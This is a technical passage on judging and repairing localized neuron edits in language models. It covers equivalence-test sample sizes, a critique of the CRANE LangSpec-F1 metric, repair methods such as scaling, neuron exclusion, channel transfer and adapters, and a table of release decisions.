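The first edit has no significant loss, but it is a worse candidate for release than the third, which has a real but acceptable loss. A rule based only on significance would pass the first and reject the third, and would reward editors for using small tests. Inconclusive results are common. With a limit of 2 points, more than two thirds of the comparisons Singh collected could show neither a difference nor equivalence.

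To plan the test, let p be the share of questions whose answers switch between right and wrong, and m the limit as a fraction. If the edit truly does no harm, the number of questions that gives an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below the limit is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² p / m².

Singh applies this formula to a stricter test that also rules out gains larger than the limit. The formula gives only a 60% chance of passing that test, but the 80% figure is correct when only losses matter. The value 1.645 is for a one-sided test at the 5% level, which requires a 90% interval. Using that interval does not change the verdicts on the limit in the table above.

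With p = 0.109, as in the 800-question test, and a limit of 3 points, n is about 750. If the edit's true loss is 1 point, 2 points remain before the limit, so m falls to 0.02 and n rises to about 1,700. A true loss of 2 points would require about 6,700 questions. The editor should take p from the pilot. At a limit of 2 points, typical values of p for compressed models imply 2,164 questions for MMLU but only 749 for GPQA, a much harder science test, because fewer of the GPQA answers changed.

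An editor who releases an edit only if it passes on every protected dataset needs no correction for multiple tests, because an edit that does too much harm to one dataset still has at most a 5% chance of passing that dataset's test. But harmless edits will often fail. A harmless edit with an 80% chance of passing each of twelve independent tests passes all twelve only 7% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 2.3 times as many questions per dataset.

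### Scoring on-target and off-target effects together

Some researchers combine the intended effect and the side effects in one number. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, did this for neurons specific to a language. They located neurons for English, Chinese and Vietnamese in Llama2-7B, set each group to zero and tested the model on a different exam in each language. If Δ is the fall on the target language, D the largest fall on any other language and S the original score on the target, then

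precision = Δ / (Δ + D), recall = Δ / S,

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Gains count as a fall of zero. The results, in percent, were:

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | |
| Located for English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| Located for Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| Located for Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
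| Random, as control for English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.13 |
| Random, as control for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |
| Random, as control for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.06 |

For Vietnamese, Δ is 14.9 and D is 10.6. Precision is 14.9/25.5 = 0.58, recall is 14.9/37.2 = 0.40, and the combined score is 0.47. For Chinese, the random neurons scored higher than the located ones, although Le and Li write that their method consistently did better than random masking.

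Even the best result was not very selective. All three exams have four options, so guessing would earn about 25%. Erasing the Vietnamese neurons removed all of the accuracy above that level in Vietnamese, but also half of it in English and two thirds of it in Chinese. The formula doesn't correct for chance, and it leaves out the Chinese loss because the English one was larger. Each language was also tested with a different exam. The Vietnamese exam, Belebele, tests reading comprehension, so it is hard to tell damage to Vietnamese from damage to reading comprehension. Belebele exists in 122 language variants, so it could have been used for all three languages.

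Very different edits can also get the same combined score. Suppose two edits are meant to erase an ability on which the model scores 50%. One lowers that score to 40% and harms nothing else. The other lowers it to 30% but also lowers the score on another dataset by 50 points. Both edits have a LangSpec-F1 of 0.33.

A release decision should therefore separately consider the smallest improvement on any related dataset, compared with the random-neuron control, and the largest loss on any protected dataset. LangSpec-F1 could still help rank many candidate masks for erasure. For enhancement, it would have to measure gains on the target instead of drops, and define recall as the gain divided by the largest gain still possible.

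Le and Li also applied their masks to the chat version of the model without locating the neurons again. Erasing the English neurons in that version lowered the English score by 3.1 points and the Vietnamese score by 7.0. The final test should use the version that users will receive, after any further training that follows the edit.

### Repairing an edit

The experiments below involve other kinds of fine-tuning or the merging of whole models, not edits to located neurons. An editor can try these repairs, but they are not proven for such edits. Those needing the fewest resources come first.

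#### Making the edit smaller

If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the edited ones, the editor can try

θ = θ₀ + s(θ₁ − θ₀)

for several values of s between 0 and 1. This requires testing but no training.

Scaling down an edit works best when the harm comes from curvature. In the earlier example, tuning the small attention model (with a = 2) for task A from w = 2 to w = 1.5 lowered A's error by 1.75 and raised B's by 0.25. Half of this edit, w = 1.75, keeps 54% of A's improvement and causes a quarter of the harm to B. When the two tasks' gradients oppose each other from the start, however, scaling reduces the benefit and the harm at about the same rate.

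The editor can also train for fewer epochs or raise the threshold so that the mask contains fewer neurons. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that larger LoRA matrices caused harm more often, which indirectly supports this.

#### Leaving some neurons out

Another option is to remove from the mask the neurons that the harmed task also needs, and then train again. The closest evidence is the freezing experiment by Li, Sen and colleagues, but it lacked a control that froze other components. Freezing some of those might also have protected the second task, since many components outside the selected set evidently matter too. In a separate check by the same group, corrupting 400 random connections lowered performance by 44% to 67%, compared with 79% to 86% for the 400 most important ones.

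Gradients allow a more precise choice of which neurons to leave out. In the earlier example with four neurons, the products of the two tasks' gradients were 2, −2, −1 and 0, which add up to −1 and predict harm. Leaving out the second neuron changes the sum to +1. Task A's loss initially falls at a rate that depends on the squares of its gradients, which are 4, 1, 1 and 0.25, so omitting that neuron reduces A's initial progress by 16%. Leaving out the third neuron as well raises the sum to +2 but reduces A's initial progress by 32%. The editor should choose the neurons on one batch of examples and check the new sum on another, since noise alone will make some neurons look harmful.

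There is no direct evidence that this screening repairs a localized edit. The closest result is the partial rollback by Ding and colleagues, who chose neurons by other measures.

*CASS* (2026) proposes to prevent such conflicts with a mask that restricts training to the components active on the new task. The method relies on different tasks having mostly separate active components. The earlier evidence suggests that tasks share most of their active neurons, in which case the mask would leave much of the conflict in place.

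#### Mixing in data from the harmed task

The editor can train the located neurons on both tasks, with a weight λ on the harmed task's loss. This may help if other neurons in the mask can learn to distinguish the tasks, but it can't resolve a conflict over a single coefficient. In the small attention model, the mixed loss is w² + λ(w − 2)², which is smallest at w = 2λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1/4, w is 0.4 and task B's error is 2.56, compared with 1 before the edit. Restoring B's original error requires λ = 1, which undoes the edit.

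In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of a mathematics model on mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. Its science score rose by 4.4 points, but its mathematics score fell by 7.0. Including a task's data in the training mix evidently does not guarantee that the model will maintain its performance on that task.

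Mixing a dataset into the training data also means that the editor needs another dataset to test the same ability. A good score on data the model has trained on no longer shows that the edit has preserved that ability.

#### Recovering a lost ability from another model

Jin and colleagues mainly aimed to restore an ability by moving a small part of one model into another. Their mathematics model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, had become worse at science than the general model from the same family. They gave both models the same science questions in nine languages and measured how much each channel's activation differed between the two. A channel is one output of a weight matrix, much like a neuron in the broad sense. For each language, they selected the 1% of channels that differed most. They then moved the mathematics model's weights for these channels 40% of the way towards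 the general model's, which changed 4.73% of the parameters.

| Model | Mathematics (English and Chinese) | Science (nine other languages) |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 78.0 | 25.5 |
| Mathematics model | 88.2 | 12.3 |
| After moving channels | 87.4 | 16.0 |
| After mixed fine-tuning only | 81.2 | 16.7 |
| After moving channels and mixed fine-tuning | 85.0 | 19.2 |

Moving the channels closed 28% of the gap in science but lowered the mathematics score by 0.8 points. The version in the last row, which changed more channels (11.35% of the parameters), closed about half the gap and did better in both subjects than fine-tuning alone. DARE, a merging method that keeps a random subset of the weight differences and scales them up, reached only 13.2 in science without fine-tuning. DARE is a rough random control, so this result suggests that choosing the channels helped.

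The science questions come from GPQA, which has four options, so the general model's average of 25.5% is no better than guessing. As with the GSM8K scores near 25%, its gain may reflect more valid answers rather than any knowledge of science.

The experiment was also easier than many repairs would be, because it preserved mathematics in two languages while restoring science in nine others. The channels selected for different languages overlapped by only about 20% to 36%, while those selected for mathematics and science overlapped by 68% in English and 81% in Arabic. Restoring science in English without harming English mathematics might therefore be much harder.

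Restoring some of the tuned neurons to their weights in the unedited model can recover the ability a localized edit lost, because the edit changed no other weights. Activations may also differ in later neurons that the edit never changed, but those neurons have no weights to restore. Carefully selecting which neurons to restore may add little over scaling the whole edit, because localized edits change so little. When Jin and colleagues merged Llama-2 models that differed much less than the Qwen pair, their method averaged 41.8, compared with 41.6 for adding the weight differences.

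#### Keeping the edit in a switchable adapter

The editor can also store the edit separately and load it only for the target task. With the edit switched off, the model is identical to the original, so this is the only option that guarantees no loss on other tasks. For the roughly 490 neurons located for GSM8K in Llama2-7B, the new rows of W_in contain about 2 million numbers, which take up 4 megabytes at 16-bit precision.

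The difficulty is deciding when to switch the edit on. If it lowers performance on emotion questions by 4 points and the system wrongly applies it to 10% of them, the average loss is 0.4 points. That may be acceptable, but the editor has to measure the error rate. The full side effect still applies to requests that need both abilities.

Automatic routing among several adapters may not keep tasks separate. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* describes a system with eight LoRA adapters that uses four for each task, so at most two tasks could have entirely separate sets. Training one adapter on several tasks in turn is also risky. *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* attributes a small loss in emotion detection partly to the limited capacity of a shared adapter. Each edit should therefore have its own adapter and a fixed rule for when to use it.

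#### Retesting after each repair

A repair is a new edit and can harm datasets that the first version did not, so the editor should repeat the whole test. If the repair involves more training, this includes the random-neuron control. Testing several repairs on the same questions also makes a false pass more likely. If five repairs all leave the true loss exactly at the limit and their tests are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes at the 5% level. So the editor should compare repairs on the examples used for choosing settings, and use the held-back test questions only once, on the version chosen for release.

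### Deciding what to do with the edit

The first two columns of the table describe the results, and a pass means that the editor has shown the loss to be below its limit:

| Intended ability | Protected datasets | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Improves on both datasets and in both formats | All pass | Release |
| Improves only on the edited dataset, in both formats | All pass | Restrict to the tested task |
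| Improves in both formats | One or more losses exceed the limit, but an adapter can keep the edit away from those requests | Restrict to the tested task |
| Improves in both formats | One or more losses exceed the limit, and the edit must stay on for every request | Repair and retest |
| Improves in both formats | No loss clearly exceeds the limit, but some intervals include it | Test more questions before deciding |
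| Improvement disappears in the second format, or the repairs use it up | Any result | Reject |

When an edit is meant to erase an ability, a lower score is an improvement. If the aim is safety, it makes no sense to restrict such an edit to the tested task. If tests on a second dataset or format show that the unwanted ability remains, the editor should repair the edit or reject it.

An edit that does no better than the random-neuron control can still be useful and safe, so this result alone doesn't rule out release. But the editor then has no grounds for saying that the edit works because of where the ability is located.
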